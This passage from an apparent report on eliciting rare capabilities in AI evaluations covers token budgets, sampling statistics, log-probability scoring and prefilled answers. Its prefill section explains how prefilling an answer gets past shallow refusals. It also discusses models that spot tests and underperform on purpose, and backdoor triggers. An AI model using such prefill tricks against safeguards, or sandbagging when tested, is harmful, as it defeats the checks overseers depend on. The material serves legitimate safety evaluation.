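So far, $p$ has been fixed, but an agent's chance of success depends on how long it can work. Evaluators usually cap the tokens in each run, and a run that reaches the cap counts as a failure. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised success by about the same amount. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a separate study of simulated attacks on whole networks, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

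The token cap also changes estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this length as the time a skilled person would need for a cyber task that the model solves 80% of the time. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI acknowledges that its 2.5-million-token cap artificially lowers success rates, but keeps it for comparing models over time. Without the cap, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a time.

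Other subjects benefit less from larger token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared the budgets that published tests typically use with much larger ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert questions in many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. But on a medical benchmark and a software one, larger budgets added only about 0.3 points. An evaluator therefore has to test several budgets and see whether the score is still rising at the largest one.

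An evaluator with a fixed total of tokens also has to choose between a few long runs and many short ones. UK AISI estimates that one of its simulated networks would take an expert about 20 hours to attack, and no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would all have failed, and a thousand such runs would probably have done no better. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting 5 million tokens among ten independent attempts raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath the same split made little difference on average, and three of the six models did worse.

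### What fits into a week

Charnock and colleagues warn that limits on how fast evaluators can send queries may prevent statistically significant results. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer allows a million tokens per minute. An evaluator who used the full limit continuously for a week would use about 10 billion tokens. The table divides these equally among 71 tasks, the number in UK AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks, with each attempt assumed to use its full token allowance.

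| Tokens per attempt | Attempts in a week | Full attempts per task | Upper bound on $p$ for a task with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (a short answer) | 5,040,000 | 70,985 | 0.004% |
| 2.5 million (a short agent run) | 4,032 | 56 | 5% |
| 50 million (a long agent run) | 201 | 2 | 78% |

A week is plenty for short questions, but for long agent runs, two failures on a task are almost no evidence about whether the model could do it. Even if the evaluator spent all 201 long runs on a single task with $p = 0.001$, the chance of seeing a success would be only 18%. Getting to 3,000 runs would take about 15 weeks. Extending the evaluation from one week to four lowers the smallest success rate the evaluator can rule out by only a factor of four.

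Money is a less severe constraint for a single task. In UK AISI's tests with a cap of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At the average price, 3,000 runs would cost $30,000, which a government institute can easily afford for a task that matters. Doing the same for all 71 tasks would cost about $2.1 million. A higher query limit is therefore one of the more useful things a developer can offer. It doesn't expose the model's internals, but it lets the evaluator collect more outputs that someone could use for distillation.

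Cost also helps evaluators judge which rare successes matter. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run, a task with $p = 0.001$ costs $10,000 per success on average. Few casual users would spend that, but a criminal group might if the target were valuable enough. UK AISI and Irregular found that as the token budget grows, the cost per success first falls because more runs succeed, then rises as extra tokens go to runs that are already hopeless.

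### Recognizing a success

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, which in effect assumes that someone can pick out the right one. This assumption is often reasonable in hacking, because an attacker can run each piece of attack code against a test system to see whether it works. But a novice with 1,000 answers to a biology question may have no practical way to tell which is correct, and checking each one in a laboratory could take weeks.

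Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that a checker's mistakes limit what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. If a user keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, the chance that this answer is right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. If $p$ is 0.001 and $f$ is 0.01, only about 9% of accepted answers are right, no matter how many attempts the user makes. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they accounted for the harm from wrong answers that passed the check.

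Feedback can also help a model search. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers within a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when they didn't. An evaluator who supplies such feedback measures what the model could do for someone with a reliable checker. In the cybersecurity tests in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised scores on hacking challenges but brought no meaningful improvement in investigating attacks. This fits the same pattern, since an agent investigating an attack may get less clear signs that it is on the right track.

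Evaluators face the same problem when they grade answers automatically. A grader that wrongly accepts one answer in 1,000 will accept about three of 3,000 attempts by a model that can't do the task, so someone has to inspect rare successes by hand before counting them. The evaluator should also choose $k$ according to how many attempts the expected attacker could realistically check, which may be thousands for a software exploit but only a handful for a laboratory procedure.

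### Prompts that never trigger the behavior

Each of these calculations applies to a single prompt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five wordings of a task has a 2% success rate and the rest have a rate of zero. An evaluator who picks one wording and tries it 3,000 times has about a 20% chance of seeing a success. Spreading the same 3,000 attempts over ten wordings raises the chance to 89%. If the first evaluator sees only failures, the 0.1% upper bound is correct, but it applies only to the wording tested.

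Repeated attempts are especially uninformative when something in the prompt holds the model back. If a model recognizes a test from the wording and deliberately underperforms, every repetition contains the same clue. Repetition can sometimes get past refusals. Jones and colleagues found that prompts the model usually refused sometimes produced useful instructions after many tries, but an evaluator can't rely on this happening.

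A backdoor is the extreme case. If a model shows a skill only when the prompt contains a hidden six-token trigger, there are far too many possible triggers to guess at random. Asking the ordinary question more often wouldn't help either, because the model might never show the skill without the trigger.

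## What token probabilities reveal that samples do not

An evaluator who can read a model's token probabilities can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear in a sample. Repeated sampling is a slower way to estimate probabilities that the model has already computed.

Each token's probability depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these conditional probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made up of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$,

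$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{T}P(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the right answer has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 given the ones before it. The whole answer then has a probability of $0.1^5$, or 0.00001. By the $3/n$ rule, an evaluator would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Scoring the answer takes a single pass through the network. The evaluator supplies the prompt and the answer together, so the network can compute the probabilities at all five positions at once. Adding the five log-probabilities gives about −11.5, the natural logarithm of 0.00001.

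The individual token probabilities also help explain why an answer is unlikely. If the first token had a probability of 0.00001 and the other four were close to 1, the product would be about the same, but for a different reason. The model might tend to open with a refusal, or it might be able to finish the answer only once it has the beginning. In either case, 1,000 samples would almost certainly contain no successes.

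### Four kinds of probability access

"Access to log-probabilities" can mean several things, and most of them aren't enough for this example.

| What the evaluator gets | What it shows about the five-token answer |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the tokens the model generates | The full probability, but only if the model happens to write the answer |
| The same, plus the likeliest few alternatives at each step | The first token's probability, if it ranks high enough; a later token's only after the model has written the earlier ones |
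| Scores for text the evaluator supplies | The full probability, in one pass |
| Full logits | Every token's probability at each position, but the evaluator still has to supply the earlier part of the answer |

The example needs the third kind, or full logits together with a way to put text where the model's answer goes. A list of alternatives may omit the relevant token even at the first step. A list of the ten most likely tokens always includes a token with a probability of 0.1, since ten others at least as likely would bring the total above 1, but a list of the top five may not.

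Charnock and colleagues list log-probabilities and logits as separate kinds of grey-box access, and define the former as the log-probabilities of output tokens. A developer could therefore keep an agreement to provide log-probabilities without letting the evaluator measure the probability the model assigns to a reference answer. OpenAI's "echo" setting allowed this until 2023. Evaluators negotiating access should explicitly ask for the log-probabilities of text they supply.

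### Less noise from the same questions

Probabilities also help when successes are common. A test score is noisy partly because the test contains only some of the questions it could have contained, and partly because the model might answer each question differently on another try. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. Let $x_i$ be the model's average score on question $i$, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of its score from one try to the next. With $n$ independent questions, the variance of the test score is

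$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}.$$

An evaluator who reads the probability of the right answer records $x_i$ itself, say 0.3, instead of a 0 or 1 that depends on luck, which removes the second term. In Miller's example, the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. Removing the second term therefore cuts the variance by two thirds. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error falls from 5 percentage points to 2.9, the same improvement as tripling the number of questions.

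Repeated sampling achieves part of this reduction. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. If the evaluator cares only about those 100 questions and not about others like them, the variance from the choice of questions no longer counts, and using token probabilities leaves no sampling noise.

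Miller advises against reducing noise by turning down the temperature so that the model always gives its most likely answer, because this can change the score. Suppose a model's chances of being right on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between a third and 1. Its average score is 67%, but at temperature zero it scores 75%, because it always correctly answers the three quarters of questions where its chance of being right was above one half.

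This method requires a question that the model can answer in its first token without reasoning first, such as a multiple-choice question. It gives an evaluator with little time a more precise estimate from the same number of queries, but it doesn't change the model's average score.

### Progress before the first success

Sampling gives no warning of a capability that is still too rare to observe. This matters because some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

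Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors replied in 2023 that the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring and from tests too small to register rare successes. The five-token answer shows how this can happen. If the probability of each token rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, the probability of the whole answer rises from 0.001% to 3% and then to 59%. On a test that requires the exact answer, the model would seem to make little progress and then improve suddenly, while the log-probabilities would rise at every step.

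In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) agreed that small tests miss rare successes but objected to switching to a smoother score. They argued that evaluators care whether a model gets the answer right, and that a smoother score doesn't explain why the success rate suddenly rises. Their method, PassUntil, keeps sampling until the model has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of around 100,000 attempts, and divides the successes by the attempts. Stopping after so few successes overestimates low success rates, on average by a factor of about two when the evaluator waits for two successes. But the method let Hu and colleagues detect rates of around $10^{-5}$ in small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test.

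Researchers found that on several tasks, each tenfold increase in a model's size divided the negative logarithm of its success rate by about the same number. For illustration, if that number were 2, three successive tenfold increases would raise a success rate of 0.001% to 0.3%, then 6%, then 24%. Using smaller models, the researchers predicted the code-writing score of a model with 2.4 billion weights to within 0.05% before training it. On some other tasks, success rates rose faster than this rule would predict, so better measurement did not make every jump predictable.

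*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that the probability of the right option doesn't predict multiple-choice scores by itself, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the right option rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while one wrong option rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the model has become more confident in the right answer but now gets the question wrong.

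*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared three formulas for forecasting how often a model would solve open-answer mathematics problems within a given number of attempts. The formulas used, respectively, training compute, the number of weights and training tokens, and the probability the model assigned to a written reference solution. The first two became stable only when the researchers included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. The third was already stable with models that used about 100,000 times less compute than the target. Its forecasts were no more accurate overall, though, and the models were an old family with at most 12 billion weights. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a similarly mixed finding from research on simpler proxy tasks, that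 emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

An outside evaluator could track a developer's models across versions by measuring the probability each assigns to reference answers. If the probability of a correct answer rose from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-8}$, samples would contain no correct answers either time, but the increase would be a reason to test the next version more thoroughly. Token probabilities also help the evaluator choose between prompts when both produce only failures, so they can indirectly raise the elicited score.

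### Estimating very rare outputs

A behavior can also be rare because very few prompts trigger it, in which case scoring one answer to one prompt reveals little. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple form of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They drew random prompts from a specified distribution, always took the model's most likely next token, and asked how often that token was a particular target. The true rates lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these rates with about 4.3 billion samples, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

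One approach was importance sampling. The evaluator draws prompts from a different distribution, $q$, in which the behavior is more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each prompt by its probability under the original distribution, $p$, divided by its probability under $q$:

$$P(\text{behavior})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{behavior}]\right].$$

If the behavior appears in 10% of prompts drawn from $q$, and each of those prompts is 10,000 times more likely under $q$ than under $p$, the behavior's estimated probability under $p$ is 0.1 divided by 10,000, or $10^{-5}$. A hundred samples from $q$ would be enough for a rough estimate. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find suitable choices of $q$.

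The other main approach splits the activations from each random prompt into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and it doesn't require finding even one prompt that triggers the behavior. Importance sampling did better in the tests, and both approaches beat plain sampling. A simpler method that used only the logits was barely better than giving the same constant estimate for every token. In this experiment, most of the benefit came from gradients and activations, which an evaluator with only token probabilities would not have.

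Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and data, but noted that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator in practice wouldn't know. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombined activations gave estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves a set of activations towards the target in stages, gave less biased but more scattered estimates. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, as a safety evaluator might, the recombined activations performed best because they tended to overestimate. Both studies used models with at most four layers and counted only single tokens, so they provide little evidence about whether a large model can, for example,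 write a working exploit.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* extends importance sampling to whole answers from models with up to 14 billion parameters. It samples answers from a steered copy of the model and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers suggest that future versions might not require steering, only logits and the ability to write the start of the model's answer. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could perhaps use it in place of the steered copy, if the developer provided each answer's probability under both models. Nobody has shown that this works, and the estimate would be unreliable if the two models wrote very differently.

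Some estimates don't require token probabilities. Eshra and colleagues ran their staged search on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using only queries, and they generated the prompts with a separate open model.

### Many ways to be right

A model can usually express a correct answer in many ways, and a reference answer is only one of them. If $C$ is the set of all correct answers and $y^*$ is the reference, then

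$$P(\text{correct})=\sum_{y\in C}P(y\mid x)\;\ge\;P(y^*\mid x).$$

The reference score is therefore a lower bound on the model's chance of answering correctly, and the true chance can be much higher. If 1,000 correct wordings each have a probability of 0.00001, the model is right 1% of the time. An evaluator would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a correct answer, but would estimate 300,000 from the score for one wording. Even a single wording can be split into tokens in several ways. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-4's tokenizer can represent "123" as one, two or three tokens.

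Jones and colleagues estimated how often Claude models would give instructions for making dangerous substances. Scoring one specific sentence took a single pass but missed the same instructions in a different word order. Scoring just one revealing keyword, given the words leading up to it, produced higher probabilities. But this method assumes that someone can start the answer for the model, and a model that refuses might never write those opening words by itself. Sampling full answers and searching them for the keyword came closest to what they wanted to know, but took much more computation. Token probabilities work best for short answers with one standard form, such as a name, a number or the letter of an option.

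### Reasoning models and agents

Most leading models now reason before they answer, and the probability of the answer depends on what they write first. If $r$ is a chain of thought and $a$ the final answer,

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r).$$

There are too many possible chains of reasoning to sum over, so the evaluator has to sample some, compute the answer's probability after each one and take the average. How many samples this saves depends on how much the reasoning determines the answer. If the answer has a probability of 1% after every chain, one chain is enough to measure it, whereas ordinary sampling would take hundreds of attempts. But suppose the right answer has a probability of 100% after one chain in 100 and 0% after the rest. The evaluator then needs about 300 chains for a 95% chance of finding a good one, the same number as with ordinary sampling. Reasoning models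 are probably often closer to the second case, since they tend to work out the answer before stating it.

Miller therefore recommends repeated sampling for questions that need a chain of thought. Evaluators can score the answer without any reasoning, but this measures a weaker version of the model. The smaller GPT-6 models that still offer log-probabilities do so only with reasoning turned off, so ordinary customers can precisely measure only the weaker version.

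Token probabilities are harder still to use with agents, because an agent that breaks into a simulated network might succeed through countless sequences of commands, and what it does next depends on what each command returns. An evaluator could compute the probability of one successful transcript, but that would be a poor estimate of how often the agent succeeds. If the model gave every token in a 10,000-token transcript a probability of 0.99, the whole transcript would have a probability of about $10^{-44}$, even for an agent that nearly always succeeds by some route. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives formulas for extending its method to reasoning and to conversations with several turns, but its experiments cover neither. An evaluator can still score single decisions, such as whether the agent picks out the vulnerable file once it has seen the directory.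 That may help explain a failure, but it doesn't give the success rate for the whole task.

### What a small probability is worth

The score in the five-token example is evidence of knowledge only if comparable wrong answers score lower, so the evaluator has to score those too. Suppose the answer is a five-digit number and each digit is one token. A model guessing at random would give each digit a probability of 0.1, so every five-digit number, including the right one, would have a probability of $10^{-5}$. If comparable wrong answers typically get $10^{-9}$ instead, the right answer is 10,000 times as probable as a typical wrong one, which is evidence of knowledge.

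Even real knowledge at this level isn't yet a usable capability, because someone relying on the model would need 100,000 attempts on average and a way to recognize the right answer. An evaluator should therefore report such a result separately from the success rate, as a sign that the model may be close to a capability.

How close a model is to giving an unlikely answer depends on how easily something else could raise that answer's probability. Rewording the request is sometimes enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used another model to rephrase harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from $5\times10^{-12}$ to 0.0015, about 300 million times higher. Fine-tuning can also raise the probability, as it did for some of the held-back facts in the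 gene-function experiment by Lu and colleagues.

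## What prefilled answers, system prompts and logit bias add

An evaluator can sometimes make an answer more likely by writing the start of it, giving the model standing instructions, or changing how the software picks each token. None of these changes the model's weights, so if the score rises, the model already had the ability, unless the added text gave away part of the solution.

### How the controls work

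When an evaluator prefills the start of an answer, the model continues as if it had written that start, so the evaluator measures $P(y\mid x,s)$ instead of $P(y\mid x)$, where $s$ is the chosen opening. A prefill helps most when a bad start is the main obstacle. For example, the five-token answer discussed earlier has a probability of 0.00001. If only the first token is unlikely, supplying it makes the right answer almost certain. If all five tokens have a probability of 0.1, supplying the first raises the answer's probability only to 0.0001.

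Some interfaces don't let the evaluator prefill the model's answer, but do let the evaluator write earlier turns of the conversation as the model. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) treats this as the weaker method, and used it on OpenAI's models because prefilling wasn't possible there.

A system prompt is a block of instructions placed before the user's message. It can assign the model a role, describe its tools, and specify the output format or what the model is allowed to do. It changes the probabilities of everything the model generates afterward, but the model can fail to follow it.

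A logit bias of $b$ multiplies a token's odds by $e^b$. A token with probability $p$ then has probability

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{b}}{1-p+p\,e^{b}}.$$

A bias of 5 raises a token's probability from 0.001 to about 0.13, and a bias of 10 raises it to 0.96. In OpenAI's example of getting the word "microwave" to appear more often on a recipe site, a bias of 1 often had no effect, 5 worked, and 10 made the word appear too often. The bias applies at every step of the answer, so it is a clumsy way to change one particular word. To bias only the first token, the evaluator has to generate that token alone, then prefill it and let the model continue without the bias.

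The software divides the raw scores by the temperature, $T$, before turning them into probabilities. This raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/T$. Odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and 3 to 1 at a temperature of 2. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens up to some total probability, such as 0.95. This usually excludes a token with a probability of 0.001, and the evaluator then can't get an answer that depends on that token, however many times they try.

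| Reason for a low score | What may help | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | A prefill that begins an answer | The model may go back to refusing |
| The answer is in the wrong format | A prefill that ends where the answer belongs, or a bias towards the permitted answers | The model may answer before it has reasoned |
| The model stops too early | A system prompt telling it to keep working, or a negative bias on the token that ends the answer | The extra text may be padding |
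| The model chooses a poor approach | A system prompt or prefill that suggests another, or a higher temperature for more variety | The suggestion may give away part of the solution |

### Refusals and the first few tokens

Prefills can get past refusals because safety training has mostly changed how models begin their replies. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the base versions, which had no safety training. On harmful answers, the two versions' token probabilities differed mostly over the first few tokens. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers prefilled its replies with an apology and a refusal.

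Conversely, when the reply already contained the start of a harmful answer, the chat versions' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. An evaluator testing capabilities can therefore learn very little about such a model's knowledge from a refusal, because safety training had barely changed the later part of the answer.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that refusals were still concentrated at the start of the answer in most models tested, but extended further into it in some. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training a model to assess a request before it answers, which spreads the effect of safety training across the whole assessment.

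Newer models may also notice that someone else wrote the opening of their answer. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions each model answered consistently. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice. When they inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice 48.6% of the time. When asked afterwards, it identified between 9% and 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on where the text was placed, and never disowned its own text.

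These tests concern preferences, so they don't show how often a prefill fails in a capability test. But a model that abandons an opening it disagrees with could also abandon one that commits it to answering a dangerous question. Matching the model's style might not prevent this, because Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model recognized that it hadn't written the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it abandoned it. A helpful-only model avoids refusals more reliably, so prefills matter most when the developer won't provide one.

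### How much a prefill raises a score

The clearest measurements come from multiple-choice tests. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tested eight open models on 14 benchmarks, with and without a prefill introducing the answer. They took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. The prefill raised average scores by 1.8 to 25.9 points, depending on the model.

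Anyone with a chat window can instead ask for the answer's letter in the prompt. For Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this instruction raised the score from 33.9% to 70.2%, nearly as much as the prefill, which raised it to 72.1%. But the instruction was less reliable. On a set of easy science questions, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 90.2% to 78.7%, while the prefill raised it to 94.7%.

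When the likeliest first token of any kind was counted as the answer, and not just the likeliest option letter, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.4% on MMLU without the prefill and 64.0% with it. The prefill raised the share of first tokens that were option letters from 9.5% to 99.3%, and about two thirds of those letters were right in both cases. It made the model put its answer where the test required it, but left the model's knowledge roughly unchanged. An evaluator who could only query the model could have let it write a full reply and used another model to find the answer. On three benchmarks where Cappelletti and colleagues compared the methods, the prefill often did better than this and took much less computation.

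Some gains from prefilling are harder to get by other means. On a mathematics test, Phi-4's score rose from 25.0% to 45.0% with the prefill, but was 24.9% with the instruction. One possible reason is that "A" can begin an ordinary sentence as well as name an option, so its probability at the start of a reply is a poor guide to the model's choice.

### Roles, permissions and formats

System prompts have a much less consistent effect. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared activations under 20 system prompts in 17 models. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a role noticeably changed the activations in 50% of layers on average, prompts that set a format in 45%, and safety instructions in only 7%, about the same as a nearly empty prompt. A prompt telling the model it had no restrictions affected almost the same layers as the safety instructions and had just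 as little effect. Telling a model that it may answer everything is therefore unlikely to elicit much more from it.

A large internal change doesn't necessarily improve performance, either. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested role prompts on nine open models and 27 tasks in *Principled Personas*. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject usually helped or made no significant difference. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, lowered scores by almost 30 points in the worst case. *More Than Just Style* (2026) reports that personality prompts lowered scores on easy science questions by 0.9 to 5.7 points in all six conditions tested.

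Instructions about how to work seem more useful than those that set a role or style. In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025), prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning were associated with higher accuracy, and those that set a role or style were associated with lower accuracy. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that the developer's default prompt tended to work best, and that urging models to follow instructions better didn't help. An evaluator is probably better off starting from the default prompt and adding what the task requires, such as a description of the tools.

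Evaluators can also enforce a format by banning every token that would break it. If the permitted tokens have a total probability of $F$, the software divides each one's probability by $F$ so that they add up to 1. This changes little when $F$ is 0.9, but when $F$ is 0.01, the model has to continue from a token it would have chosen at most once in a hundred tries. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a model that is about to write "89,000" when the format forbids commas. The model might then write "890000", which is a valid number but the wrong answer.

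Researchers disagree about how much a required format harms a model's answers. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that required formats lowered accuracy for most combinations of open model, task and format, compared with free writing. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) kept the prompt and format the same, and found that banning invalid tokens gave equal or better results. The two findings are compatible if most of the loss comes from asking a model to reason and produce a strict format at once. Letting the model reason freely first recovers most of the lost accuracy, and recent closed models lose almost none. The difference can be large for a small model. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), a model with a billion weights solved 15.24% of a set of school mathematics problems under a strict format, and 39.0% when it wrote a free draft first.

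### Choosing a temperature

The effect of temperature depends on the test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that temperature changed scores by up to 15% across nine models and three datasets. But in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), raising it from 0 to 1 changed the rate of complete recall by less than half a percentage point in four recent models. A temperature of 0 can also leave a damaged or heavily compressed model stuck repeating itself. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one such model had 60.6% accuracy at 0 and 65.0% at 0.6, where it looped less.

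A stronger claim is that some problems are solvable only at certain temperatures. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew 1,024 answers per question at each of 12 temperatures. Counting a question as solved if any answer was right, they solved 7.3 percentage points more questions than with 1,024 answers at a single temperature. Much of this gain could come from having 12 times as many answers. To check, they drew about 13,000 answers per question at one temperature, using one model on a mathematics contest. After they excluded lucky guesses, the extra answers solved nothing beyond the first 1,024. Varying the temperature added 6.67 percentage points, which is only two of the contest's 30 problems.

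Their example of a temperature-specific problem is also weak. The model solved it twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never in 1,024 attempts at 0.9. By the $3/n$ rule, 1,024 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, which is higher than the 0.2% observed at 0.7.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the success rate changes with temperature, typically using 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak. The best mixture of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts, but most of this advantage disappeared when they tuned one temperature to the number of attempts. An evaluator who can set the temperature can therefore get most of the benefit by choosing one that suits the number of attempts. An evaluator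 who can't must use the developer's default, which may suit single answers better than thousands of attempts at a hard task. Charnock and colleagues add that control over sampling helps outsiders check and interpret the results developers report.

### Writing into the reasoning

Reasoning models make an ordinary prefill less useful. If the evaluator writes the start of the visible answer, the model may continue from there and skip its reasoning. In *ThinkPilot* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), making three models skip their reasoning lowered their average scores on mathematics and science by 6 to 21 points. If the model reasons first, it has already chosen its approach, and often decided whether to refuse, before the visible answer begins. An equivalent prefill for these models would require the evaluator to write the start of the hidden reasoning, or edit it partway through, and let the model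 continue. This takes more access than reading the raw chain of thought, and Wang and colleagues note that some closed models don't support it.

Prefilling the start of a model's reasoning has modest measured benefits for ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues used an automated search to find good openings. The best ones raised average accuracy by 3.2 points for a small model, and by 0.1 and 0.6 points for two larger ones. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a test in which models had to obey precise instructions, such as writing without commas. Starting the reasoning with a reminder of the instruction raised scores by 3.0 to 6.7 points. For the model that gained most, putting the reminder in the prompt instead gave a score only 1.9 points lower.

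Prefilling may help more on harder tasks. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that an incorrect first step substantially lowers the accuracy of the final answer, so a model that tends to start badly could have skills it rarely shows. *Thinking Seeds* (2026) took partial reasoning from an earlier snapshot of a model and let the finished model complete it. On difficult benchmarks, with eight or more attempts, this reached solutions the finished model rarely found from the prompt alone. To try this, an outside evaluator would need both the earlier snapshot and the ability to write into the finished model's reasoning.

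The effect of inserted text also depends on where it comes from. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared ways of changing a model's reasoning in scenarios about blackmail and whistleblowing. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other models or other contexts, had almost no effect on what the model did. Sentences the model itself produced when the researchers resampled that point in its reasoning had larger effects. Edits to o3's reasoning did change its conduct, so outside text sometimes works. But an evaluator who sees no change after inserting a handwritten hint shouldn't conclude that the model lacks the skill. An evaluator who can stop the reasoning, sample several continuations and resume from the most promising one could run a better test.

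### What a forced answer measures

A model's success rate after a prefill can be far higher than its rate without one. If $C$ is the set of correct answers, the only guarantee is that

$$P(C\mid x)\;\ge\;P(s\mid x)\,P(C\mid x,s).$$

Suppose a model answers correctly half the time when its answer is prefilled with a certain opening, but writes that opening on its own only once in 10,000 attempts. Without the prefill, this guarantees a success rate of only 0.005%. The 50% rate applies to anyone who has the weights, because they can always prefill the opening. It may greatly overstate what customers can get from a product that doesn't offer prefills, so an evaluator should report the two rates separately.

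The wording of the prefill also affects the result. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes tests of ten prefills on models trained to conceal something. For some of the models, success depended heavily on the exact wording. The researchers chose the prefill on one set of questions before using it on others. An evaluator who tries only one prefill and sees no improvement has learned little about whether others would work.

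Like tampering with the weights, a prefill can make a model comply without making it competent. If the prefill introduces a set of instructions, a model that can't produce the correct procedure will probably still write something that looks like one. An awkward prefill can also make a capable model give a worse answer than it would have written freely. To check for this, an evaluator can use the same prefill on harmless questions of similar difficulty that the model doesn't refuse. If the prefill lowers the score on those questions, it is probably lowering the score on the dangerous ones too.

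## What fine-tuning access adds

Unlike prompts, prefills and sampling settings, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can bring out skills that an evaluator's prompts missed.

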